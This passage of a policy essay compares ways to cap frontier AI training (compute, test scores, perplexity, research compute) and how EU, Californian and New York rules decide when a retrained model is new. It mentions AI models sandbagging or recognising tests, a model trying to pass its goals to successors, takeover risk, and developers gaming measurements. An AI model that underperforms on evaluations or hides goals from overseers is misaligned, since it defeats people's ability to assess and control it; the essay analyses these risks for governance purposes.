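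Simple physics supports Kristensen's point about capability. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so a bomb that lands twice as close to its target needs only an eighth of the yield. By outside estimates, the B61-12 yields up to 50 kilotons, and the most powerful version it replaced yielded up to 360, or 7.2 times as much. The smaller bomb could destroy the same hardened target, with less fallout, if it were about 1.9 times as accurate. Supporters saw this as a way to destroy the same targets with less harm to civilians, while critics worried that a president would be more willing to use such a bomb.

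Both arguments concern the tail kit, which the statute's definitions don't cover. The kit is neither a pit nor a canned subassembly, so it can't make the bomb new. It also doesn't make the bomb "modified", because only changes to the core count. The National Nuclear Security Administration completed the first B61-12 in 2021 and the last at the end of 2024, so the country finished the programme while people still disagreed about whether it had produced a new weapon.

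### The W93

The W93, a planned warhead for submarine-launched missiles, has a new number and its own programme in the budget. Congress first funded it for 2021. Officials have said that its main nuclear components will draw on designs already in service or tested before 1992, and that it won't require an explosive test. It is still in development, and the government has planned to start production in the mid-2030s.

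That assurance doesn't settle whether the W93 is new. If both core components match types in the 2002 stockpile, it counts as an existing weapon under the statute, despite its number. If either component comes from a design that the laboratories tested but never put into production, the W93 is new. The officials' wording fits either case, because a component successfully tested before 1992 may not have been in the stockpile in 2002.

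The question may soon arise for smaller weapons too. Senators Edward Markey, who introduced the House freeze resolution in the 1980s, and Jeff Merkley have asked the defence secretary about plans for new lower-yield weapons and requested a classified briefing, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*. Engineers could give an existing warhead a lower yield by altering its core. Under the statute, such a warhead would be "modified" if the change served a new military requirement, and new only if it contained a core component from outside the 2002 stockpile.

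## Compute, capability and prediction-error limits for AI training

Proposals to limit AI training choose a quantity to measure because an AI model, unlike a warhead, has no core component that could show whether it is new. The main candidates are the computing used in one training run, the model's scores on tests of ability, its error in predicting text, and the computing a company uses for research. Under each of these limits, a developer can still build a stronger successor, though in a different way.

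### Computing used in one run

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². A common estimate of a run's size is six operations per weight for each training token, where a token is a short piece of text. A model with 20 billion weights, trained on 8 trillion tokens, would need 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the threshold for the ban.

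Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting them too high much worse than setting them too low. The ban would have stopped OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Assuming each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would take about 18 days to complete a run of 10²² FLOP, which requires no approval. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about five years. The chip limit therefore makes it very slow to break the ban in secret with a single legal cluster.

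Better training methods are the main way around the ban. Suppose a developer trained its current model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the treaty. It may not train another model that size. But at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a new model trained at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the old one after two years. After three years, it would match a model trained with three times the old one's compute.

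A run of C operations t years from now matches a run of C × rᵗ operations today, where r is the yearly improvement factor. The threefold rate is only an estimate, and errors in it compound each year. The table compares the threefold rate with a slower and a faster assumed rate.

| Yearly improvement | Run at the limit after 1 year equals | After 2 years | After 4 years | Time to match a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today |
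|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| Threefold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| Fivefold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 17 months |

These figures assume that better methods help small runs as much as large ones, which may not be true of every method.

Runs small enough to need no approval would also produce more capable models over time. At the threefold yearly rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would match today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs after about 4.2 years. A developer could then train, without approval, a model as capable as the strongest one the treaty allowed at the start.

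The parties could lower the limits to compensate. If progress continued at the threefold rate, they would have to cut the upper limit to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two to hold ability steady. The draft allows such changes, but each cut would need agreement, and an automatic schedule would set the wrong limits whenever progress differed from the forecast.

Scher and colleagues instead rely on their restrictions on research, which they would enforce partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Enforcing them is likely to be harder than finding chips, because a training run needs thousands of expensive machines, while a researcher can write down a better method in a few pages and keep it until the treaty ends.

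### Scores on tests of ability

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do to caps on computing. Under his proposal, a regulator could block a developer from training or deploying a model beyond a threshold unless the developer made what he calls "corresponding improvements in safety and security". A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and his essay proposes no values for them.

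Efficiency gains do not weaken this kind of limit, because it applies to any model that crosses the threshold, even one trained with a third of the computing. A developer also cannot avoid the limit by calling the successor a replacement or an update, because the name does not change the model's score.

But a developer with good enough safeguards may cross the threshold, so a much stronger successor can be lawful. The agency would have to decide how much added security a given gain in ability requires, though the two have no common unit.

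Tests during training can also detect a breach only after it has happened. Suppose the limit is 155 on an index of ability, and a developer's weekly tests give scores of 151, 154 and 157. By the third test, the developer already has weights that exceed the limit, and stopping the run does not remove them.

A safety margin would help. If no model had ever gained more than four points in a week, a developer that stopped at 151 could expect to stay within the limit. But this depends on past gains predicting future ones. AI Futures Project wants companies to have contingency plans in case a training run produces a more capable model than expected, which suggests it doesn't think forecasts will always be good enough.

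Amodei would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model, at which point it can only forecast the model's ability. He wants regulators to follow a well-defined process before they block training. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block training, but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment science.

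AI Futures Project warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests of AI research, which is known as sandbagging. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability. They could also use AI systems to search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to fail. AI Futures Project would also keep some tests private.

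A developer could get the same advantage without cheating if the rule doesn't fix the test conditions. With the same weights, a model might score 153 with a short time limit and no tools, and 158 with a search engine and an hour to work. If the agency tests only under the first conditions, the developer can deploy the model under the second without training past the threshold.

### Prediction error

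On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

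Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. The perplexity is e raised to that power, or 2.15, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would have a log-perplexity of 0, so lower numbers mean better models.

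The Vanguard USA (2026) reports figures published by OpenAI. The table converts them, assuming natural logarithms. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A later model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
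| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The step from 0.76 to the top of that range is 0.06, compared with 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki wrote that he does not know what the new abilities will be. The range is extrapolated from one company's models, so it is better evidence that OpenAI expects a change soon than that any particular number is dangerous.

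OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He did not specify the first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

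Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman argued that discussing perplexity could further the aims of the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the proposal.

One argument for basing limits on prediction error is that tests of ability may become less reliable. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may deliberately perform below its ability. Prediction error is arguably less affected, because a developer can measure it on a pretrained model before training it to act on its own.

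### What prediction error leaves out

Pachocki listed several weaknesses himself. Developers train their models on different data and evaluate them on different text. Perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest value a model can reach. A model can also become more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, without its perplexity falling.

Because of the last weakness, a successor could easily comply. A developer could stop pretraining at a log-perplexity of 0.71, just before reaching a limit of 0.70, and then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The model could become much more capable while the pretrained model's log-perplexity stayed at 0.71.

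OpenAI measured its figures on held-out text from its own internal code, so they can't be applied directly to another company's model. OpenAI would have to share private code, or the companies would need a new test set, which would change all the numbers, including the expected range.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a less accurate model can have lower perplexity if it is more confident. Suppose two models each answer ten questions that have two possible answers. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so its preferred answer is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its log-perplexity is 0.14. A limit set at a log-perplexity of 0.3 would stop the second model and allow the first.

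In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that companies split text into tokens differently. He wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit.

To see why, suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 0.25. If the word is one token, the log-perplexity is 1.39. If the word is two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole word still has a probability of 0.25, but the log-perplexity, which is averaged over tokens, falls to 0.69. The table uses invented figures to show the same effect on a longer passage that two models predict equally well.

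| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the passage | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Sum of the negative logarithms | 760 | 760 |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Average per character | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, only the second model would breach the limit. A developer could also raise its score deliberately by using longer tokens. If its next model scored 0.66 on the same passage with 1,000 tokens, a version that split the passage into 900 longer tokens and predicted it equally well would score 0.73.

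Dividing by characters instead of tokens easily solves the technical problem, though the published figures would still need converting before anyone could use them as a common limit. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam responded to the objection by saying that the adjustment was not hard and that nobody had made a specific proposal yet. Davidmanheim accepted that the wording left room for the adjustment, but thought that a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave competitors to explain why the rule needed adjusting.

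Deliberate gaming is harder to rule out. Developers usually want their models to score well on tests, but a developer near this limit would want its model to predict badly. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, thought a developer could surely raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cared about.

A developer can inflate a model's measured prediction error during a test. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.67, and its developer adds a final step that multiplies every probability by 0.9 and spreads the remaining tenth evenly over all possible tokens. This raises the log-perplexity by up to 0.105, to nearly 0.78, but the most likely token at each point stays the same. The developer can remove the step after the test. An inspector would probably catch this by examining the model and its code, but would not catch it from the scores alone.

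Davidmanheim replied that a pretrained model's perplexity was still harder to game than most plausible measures, unless a developer intentionally sabotaged the model on a known set of text. He agreed with Stein-Perlman that a limit on pretraining alone was insufficient, and would have preferred to stop all training until developers agreed on rules.

### Computing used for research

Stein-Perlman objected more broadly to any limit on the models a company may create, because the company can keep improving its methods while it waits. If it spends a year below a threshold and its methods become three times as efficient, its first run after the limit lifts will match one that would have needed three times the compute a year earlier. Anyone who stole the methods could use them immediately.

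He preferred a cap on the computing that a company uses for research. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing, and an independent auditor would verify the disclosures. The companies would then shift computing from capability research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In one example, capability research falls from 64 percent of a company's computing to 19 percent, while serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent.

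This differs considerably from a cap on single runs. Suppose a company can perform 10²⁷ operations a year (an invented figure). Under the draft treaty's limit, without its restrictions on research, the company could do a thousand runs of 10²⁴ FLOP and use them to find better methods. A 15 percent research cap would leave it 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for experiments and training together. It could use all of that to train one successor, in a run 150 times larger than the treaty would allow, but would then have nothing left for experiments that year.

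The research cap should therefore slow the efficiency gains that erode a limit on single runs. The size of this effect depends on whether researchers need computing to find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that they do. In its model, if computing grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable because it excludes the possibility that AI systems could rapidly improve their own software without more computing.

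Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think a year's delay is probably still too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more lasting policy. They advocate the cap, and their estimate depends on companies obeying it.

A percentage limit also rises as a company's computing grows. If the company triples its computing to 3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, its 15 percent also triples, to 4.5 × 10²⁶. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* avoids this by proposing a hard cap on total research computing, with a progressive tax below the cap. It also proposes a cap on individual training runs as a backstop against evasion.

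A company could also disguise research as service to customers. It could have another company use its model to generate training data and then buy that data, or it could train on its customers' conversations with the model. AI Futures Project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data.

Companies could also disguise capability research as safety research, since much safety research also improves capability. AI Futures Project suggests that companies publish the code and results from the computing they set aside for safety. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. AI Futures Project would start by setting aside about 5 percent of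 computing, a share small enough that spending it all on capability would do no great harm, and raise it to perhaps 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

To check a cap, an auditor needs a record of every job, including its hours of chip time, the model and the data. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede on the proposal's website that their basic method would not withstand companies determined to evade it. They argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

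Other restrictions would need much the same records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit on research inputs by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored chips. This applies even to rules that do not mention computing, such as waiting periods.

### Research caps or approval by safety case

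A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to train or use. A rule based on safety cases lets a developer proceed if it persuades an assessor, however much compute it uses. Amodei's thresholds resemble this approach, because a developer could cross them once its safeguards were adequate. Lifland disagrees and thinks research caps are more promising.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project thought a well-run risk-approval system would be better than a fixed share of computing. A fixed share adds most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, but the project most wanted to slow progress later, when going too fast would be more dangerous and models could help more with safety research.

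Approval also gives companies a reason to choose safer methods. Suppose a company catches its model trying to pass its own goals on to the next model. A research cap would let the company keep using the model within its allotted share, but an assessor could insist that the company withdraw the model until it fixes the problem.

AI Futures Project illustrated the approach with a maximum risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. If the companies ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent, assuming the risks are independent across months and companies. If the rule slowed development and stretched the dangerous period to three years, the monthly limit would have to be about half as high to keep the total risk the same. An assessor would have to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a half-percent risk for an event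 that has never happened.

AI Futures Project's case for research caps rests largely on this difficulty. Companies would press assessors to accept that their models were safe, and a government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A cap on computing would apply equally to every frontier company, and an auditor could check it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The project had already said in August that risk approval needed more preparation than the other options, so it can prefer caps now and approval later without contradicting itself.

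Amodei's approach works better if assessors are competent and safeguards improve quickly, because it doesn't hold back a model that a company has made safe. If nobody can yet judge a safety case reliably, a research cap is better because it slows development even when the assessors are wrong.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as similar to or slightly better than limits on which models companies may use for research, though they say they may change their minds. Setting political feasibility aside, they would adopt both, because the cap would slow research immediately and the limits on models would matter more over the long term.

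## When a retrained model counts as a new model

A cap on research computing applies equally to building a new model and improving an old one. A halt on new models needs a rule for distinguishing the two, as do some laws that require developers to report on their models. The European Union compares the computing used for a change with the computing used to train the original model, while California and New York add the two amounts together. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a fixed limit on further training of any model older than the treaty.

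### One third of the original compute

The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The provider must document the model and summarize its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

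The EU AI Act doesn't specify when a company that further trains someone else's model becomes a provider itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than one third as much compute as the original developer spent on training the model. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

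If a model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company that modifies it becomes a provider when the modification uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose someone modifies this model three times, each time using 20 percent of the original compute, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether the result counts as a new model depends on which amount of compute is divided by which.

| Change | This change, as a share of the original | This change, as a share of the model it starts from | All changes so far, as a share of the original |
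|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 17% | 40% |
| Third | 20% | 14% | 60% |

Only the last column passes one third, at the second change. The guidelines refer to "the modification" in the singular and have no rule for adding up several. If three companies each made one change, it would be harsh to hold the second responsible for the first's work. But treating the changes separately would make the rule easy to avoid if one company made all three in a month. The Commission promises a case-by-case assessment, so it could treat these situations differently.

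If a company doesn't know how much compute went into the model it is modifying and can't estimate it, the European Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, the first 20 percent change would make a company a provider only if it couldn't find out the original figure. Developers who keep their compute secret can therefore leave their customers with legal obligations they would otherwise avoid.

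The Commission also accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 percent. Suppose a company reports using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30 percent of the original compute. If both figures are off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true share could be as low as 16 percent or as high as 56 percent. SALT II, by comparison, used a margin of five percent to decide whether a missile was new.

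The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed amount because training on a given quantity of text takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed amount would cover a modest change to a very large model but not a thorough reworking of a small one. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach a third at present and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* likewise says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

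### Later versions by the same developer

The one-third test applies only when someone other the original provider modifies a model. For the original provider, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting when its large pretraining run starts. Any later development by that provider, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that this later work is "never a new model".

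If the developer of the 3 × 10²⁵ model makes the three changes itself, it still has one model. The same would be true if it spent ten times the original compute on reinforcement learning and sold the result under a new name. Only another large pretraining run would start a new lifecycle. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, it can be unclear who counts as the modifier, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

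This makes sense for the AI Act, because a provider's duties last as long as the model does. The provider has to keep the documentation current and assess systemic risk continuously, so it gains little by calling a new version the same model. It also has to keep a running total of training compute. If a provider adds 20 percent to the compute of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total reaches 1.08 × 10²⁵. The model is still legally the same, but the Act now presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

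Under a halt on new models, the EU's definition would have the opposite effect. A retrained model that counted as the same model would be exempt, so a developer could retrain its existing models without limit. Anyone borrowing the definition for a moratorium would have to replace the duties that make such a broad definition safe.

### Adding up the compute in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information about "frontier models", which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

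With this method, a developer gains nothing by splitting a large change into smaller ones. Suppose it trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then makes three changes, each using 20 percent of that amount, or 1.4 × 10²⁵. The total rises to 8.4 × 10²⁵, 9.8 × 10²⁵ and then 1.12 × 10²⁶. The third change makes it a frontier model, as a single change three times as large would have done.

Counting total operations works less well when two companies share the training. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds the threshold, but neither company used that much computing by itself. California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the specification. This could mean that neither company is a frontier developer, or that the second one is, because the specification expressly includes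 the original run, whoever paid for it.

Once a model exceeds the compute threshold, further compute doesn't change its status, so the law needs another test for when a retrained model counts as new. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a new report.

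A company therefore writes its own test for when a model is "substantially modified", and must then follow it. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantially modified models but needn't publish a framework, so they may have no written test. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. The department isn't required to review the definition of "substantially modified", which would meet neither criterion well.

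New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same words as California's definition. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the amendment replaced this with California's definition.

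The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" to the developer's framework. It is slightly more demanding than California's law, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the question, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" it. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A cautious company therefore has a reason to set a vague or generous test, since a strict one only creates more ways to break the law.

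### A fixed limit on changing old models

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training and forbids any such run above 10²³ FLOP. It has no test for whether retraining makes an old model new. The drafters limit changes to existing models because nobody can recall weights that are already public, but they don't derive the 10²³ figure in their notes.

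For the model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 1/300 of the original compute, and the Commission's threshold is 100 times higher. Because the limit is the same for every model, small models can be retrained on much more data than large ones. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, a developer could train a model with 20 billion weights on about 830 billion more tokens, but a model with a trillion weights on only about 17 billion. The Commission wanted to avoid this disparity, but the disparity suits a treaty aimed at the strongest models.

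The draft is ambiguous about whether its post-training limit applies to newer models. It defines post-training as any training run "executed after a model's pre-training", regardless of when the model was made. Suppose a developer pretrains a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total of 7 × 10²³ FLOP is within the general limit for new models, but the reinforcement learning exceeds the post-training limit. The drafters' notes describe that limit as meant for models older than the agreement, so a developer relying on the notes would disagree with an inspector relying on the text about whether the run is allowed.

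For training runs below the limit but above 10²² FLOP, the draft allows only techniques on an approved list and requires that inspectors receive the training code and data beforehand. An earlier version, Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, treated 30 days without a reply as approval, though the agency could extend the period. The later draft instead requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

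The table applies the rules to a model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rule | Three changes of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each | One change of 9 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, changes by another company that knows the original figure | Unclear from the second change on | Modifier is not a provider |
| EU guidelines, changes by the original provider | Same model | Same model |
| California and New York | Total of 4.8 × 10²⁵, not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
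| Scher draft | Forbidden, at 60 times the limit | Allowed with inspectors' approval |

### Changes that leave the weights alone

None of these compute counts rises when a developer gives a finished model better instructions, a search engine or more time to produce an answer. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", so neither of their training limits applies unless the developer changes the model's parameters.

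According to a State Assembly analysis, an earlier California bill defined "post-training modification" much more broadly, as changing a model's capabilities "by any means". The examples included giving the model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software.

That definition reflects what users experience, since tools can greatly change what a model can do. But under a halt, a hospital that connected a chatbot to its records would count as modifying a model. Inspectors would have to watch ordinary use everywhere instead of large groups of chips. SB 53's phrase "substantially modified" could cover a major new tool, because it isn't limited to training, but each large developer decides for itself whether it does.

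### Models already on the market

A grandfather clause exempts models that existed on a given date, so it needs a rule for when an old model has changed too much to keep the exemption. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 111(3) gives providers of models released before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply, rather than a permanent exemption.

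The European Commission applies this extension to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Suppose one company released a model in July 2025 and doubled its training compute through reinforcement learning a year later. The retrained model would still have until August 2027 to comply. If another company released a weaker model in September 2025, it had to comply from the day of release, and the Commission could fine it from August 2026.

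The original provider can retrain a model any amount without ending the extension, but a new large pretraining run ends it because that run begins a new model. An outsider who modifies the old model with more than a third of its original training compute presumably loses the extension too, since the outsider becomes the provider of a model that wasn't on the market in time. The extension expires on a fixed date whatever the developer has done to the model, which limits the damage from allowing unlimited retraining. A moratorium that exempted old models for its whole length would lack that limit.

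Under Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, is generally exempt from the Act's high-risk rules if it is already in use when those rules begin to apply. It loses the exemption if its design undergoes "significant changes", which the Act's recitals equate with a substantial modification. Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the provider planned for it in its original assessment under the Act. An exempt system never needed that assessment, so there may be no plan to compare the change with.

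California and New York have a weaker form of grandfathering. They require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model already deployed needs no report until the developer substantially modifies it. The New York State Senate text closes part of this gap by also barring a large frontier developer from operating any frontier model in the state, including older ones, without filing a disclosure statement.

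The choice of date matters for unfinished models. The EU uses the date of release, so a model still in training on 2 August 2025 got no extension, though the Commission invited its developer to discuss any difficulties. Scher and colleagues ask whether an AI was "created" before the treaty. Suppose a training run has used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty takes effect. If the half-trained weights aren't yet an AI, the run is over the limit for new models and has to stop. If they are, the developer may train them further in runs of up to 10²³ FLOP. The developer would therefore benefit from halting the run just before the treaty takes effect and declaring the model finished.

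### How much ability a little retraining adds

These tests use compute as a proxy for how much a model has changed. That works only if small amounts of further training produce small changes, and the best-documented case suggests otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised its base model's average score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The run took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of the roughly 2.8 million used to train the base model.

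Scher and colleagues put the base model, DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chips did as much computing per hour in both stages, the run used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is almost exactly Scher and colleagues' limit for post-training and about a ninth of the Commission's threshold. The true figure may be lower, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which tends to use chips less efficiently. However, the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite suggest a higher figure, with a total of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which was built from V3. Taken literally, the difference would put R1's further training right at the Commission's one-third threshold, but both figures are rounded.

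The gain in ability is also easy to overstate. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check the answers, and the base model is a poor baseline because it had not yet learned to answer questions properly. The ordinary chat version of V3, a fairer baseline, scored about 39 percent. The score roughly doubled from there, which is still a much larger change than one would expect from 4 percent more compute.

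Developers have also started to use far more compute for this stage. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. An outsider who retrained someone else's model on that scale would easily pass the one-third threshold, but the EU would still count it as the same model if its own developer did the retraining.

The one-third test therefore misses some changes that users would find dramatic. The European Commission says that a modification above the threshold should produce a significant change, but it doesn't claim that smaller ones won't. The test may be good enough for deciding who fills in the documentation. A limit near 10²³ FLOP is closer to what a halt on capability gains would need, though a developer could have stayed under it by splitting a run like DeepSeek's in two.

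### Distillation

Distillation fits compute tests badly because a student model can gain a teacher model's abilities without the teacher's training compute being counted toward the student's total. Suppose a company's teacher model has 500 billion weights and took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The teacher generates a trillion tokens of text, at about two operations per weight for each token, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The company then trains a student with 20 billion weights on that text, using 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

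To decide whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student's total is 1.12 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company first makes the text public, the Commission also leaves out the compute used to generate it, since nobody could tell that text from other public data. The total then falls by almost 90 percent. Under the Scher draft, the student is a new model well below the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

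An earlier New York State Senate print of the RAISE bill also treated any model that a developer produced from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" as a frontier model. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that its model fell outside this definition because it was noticeably weaker than the original, or no smaller. Neither the amended law nor SB 53 has such a provision, so a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

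Distilling into an existing model can take even less computation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on the same mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of that size. If each example had 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek made three passes through the data, the fine-tuning took about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the amount at which Scher and colleagues would require any approval.

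### Old checkpoints and merged weights

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. A developer can return to an old checkpoint and continue pretraining on new data, perhaps with more compute than before. Under the EU guidelines, this might count as later development of the same model or as a new "large pre-training run" that begins a new model. The Commission describes a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities, and a second run of equal size arguably does that too. In either case, the compute used to produce the original weights counts toward the threshold for systemic risk.

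The Scher draft is stricter, since it counts continued pretraining of an old model as post-training, which has to stay within 10²³ FLOP. A developer might try to avoid this limit by copying an old model's weights into a larger network, adding new layers and calling the result a new AI with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The definition doesn't specify how many weights a model can inherit before it counts as the old one. A simple fix would be to apply the lower limit whenever training starts from any weights that existed before the treaty.

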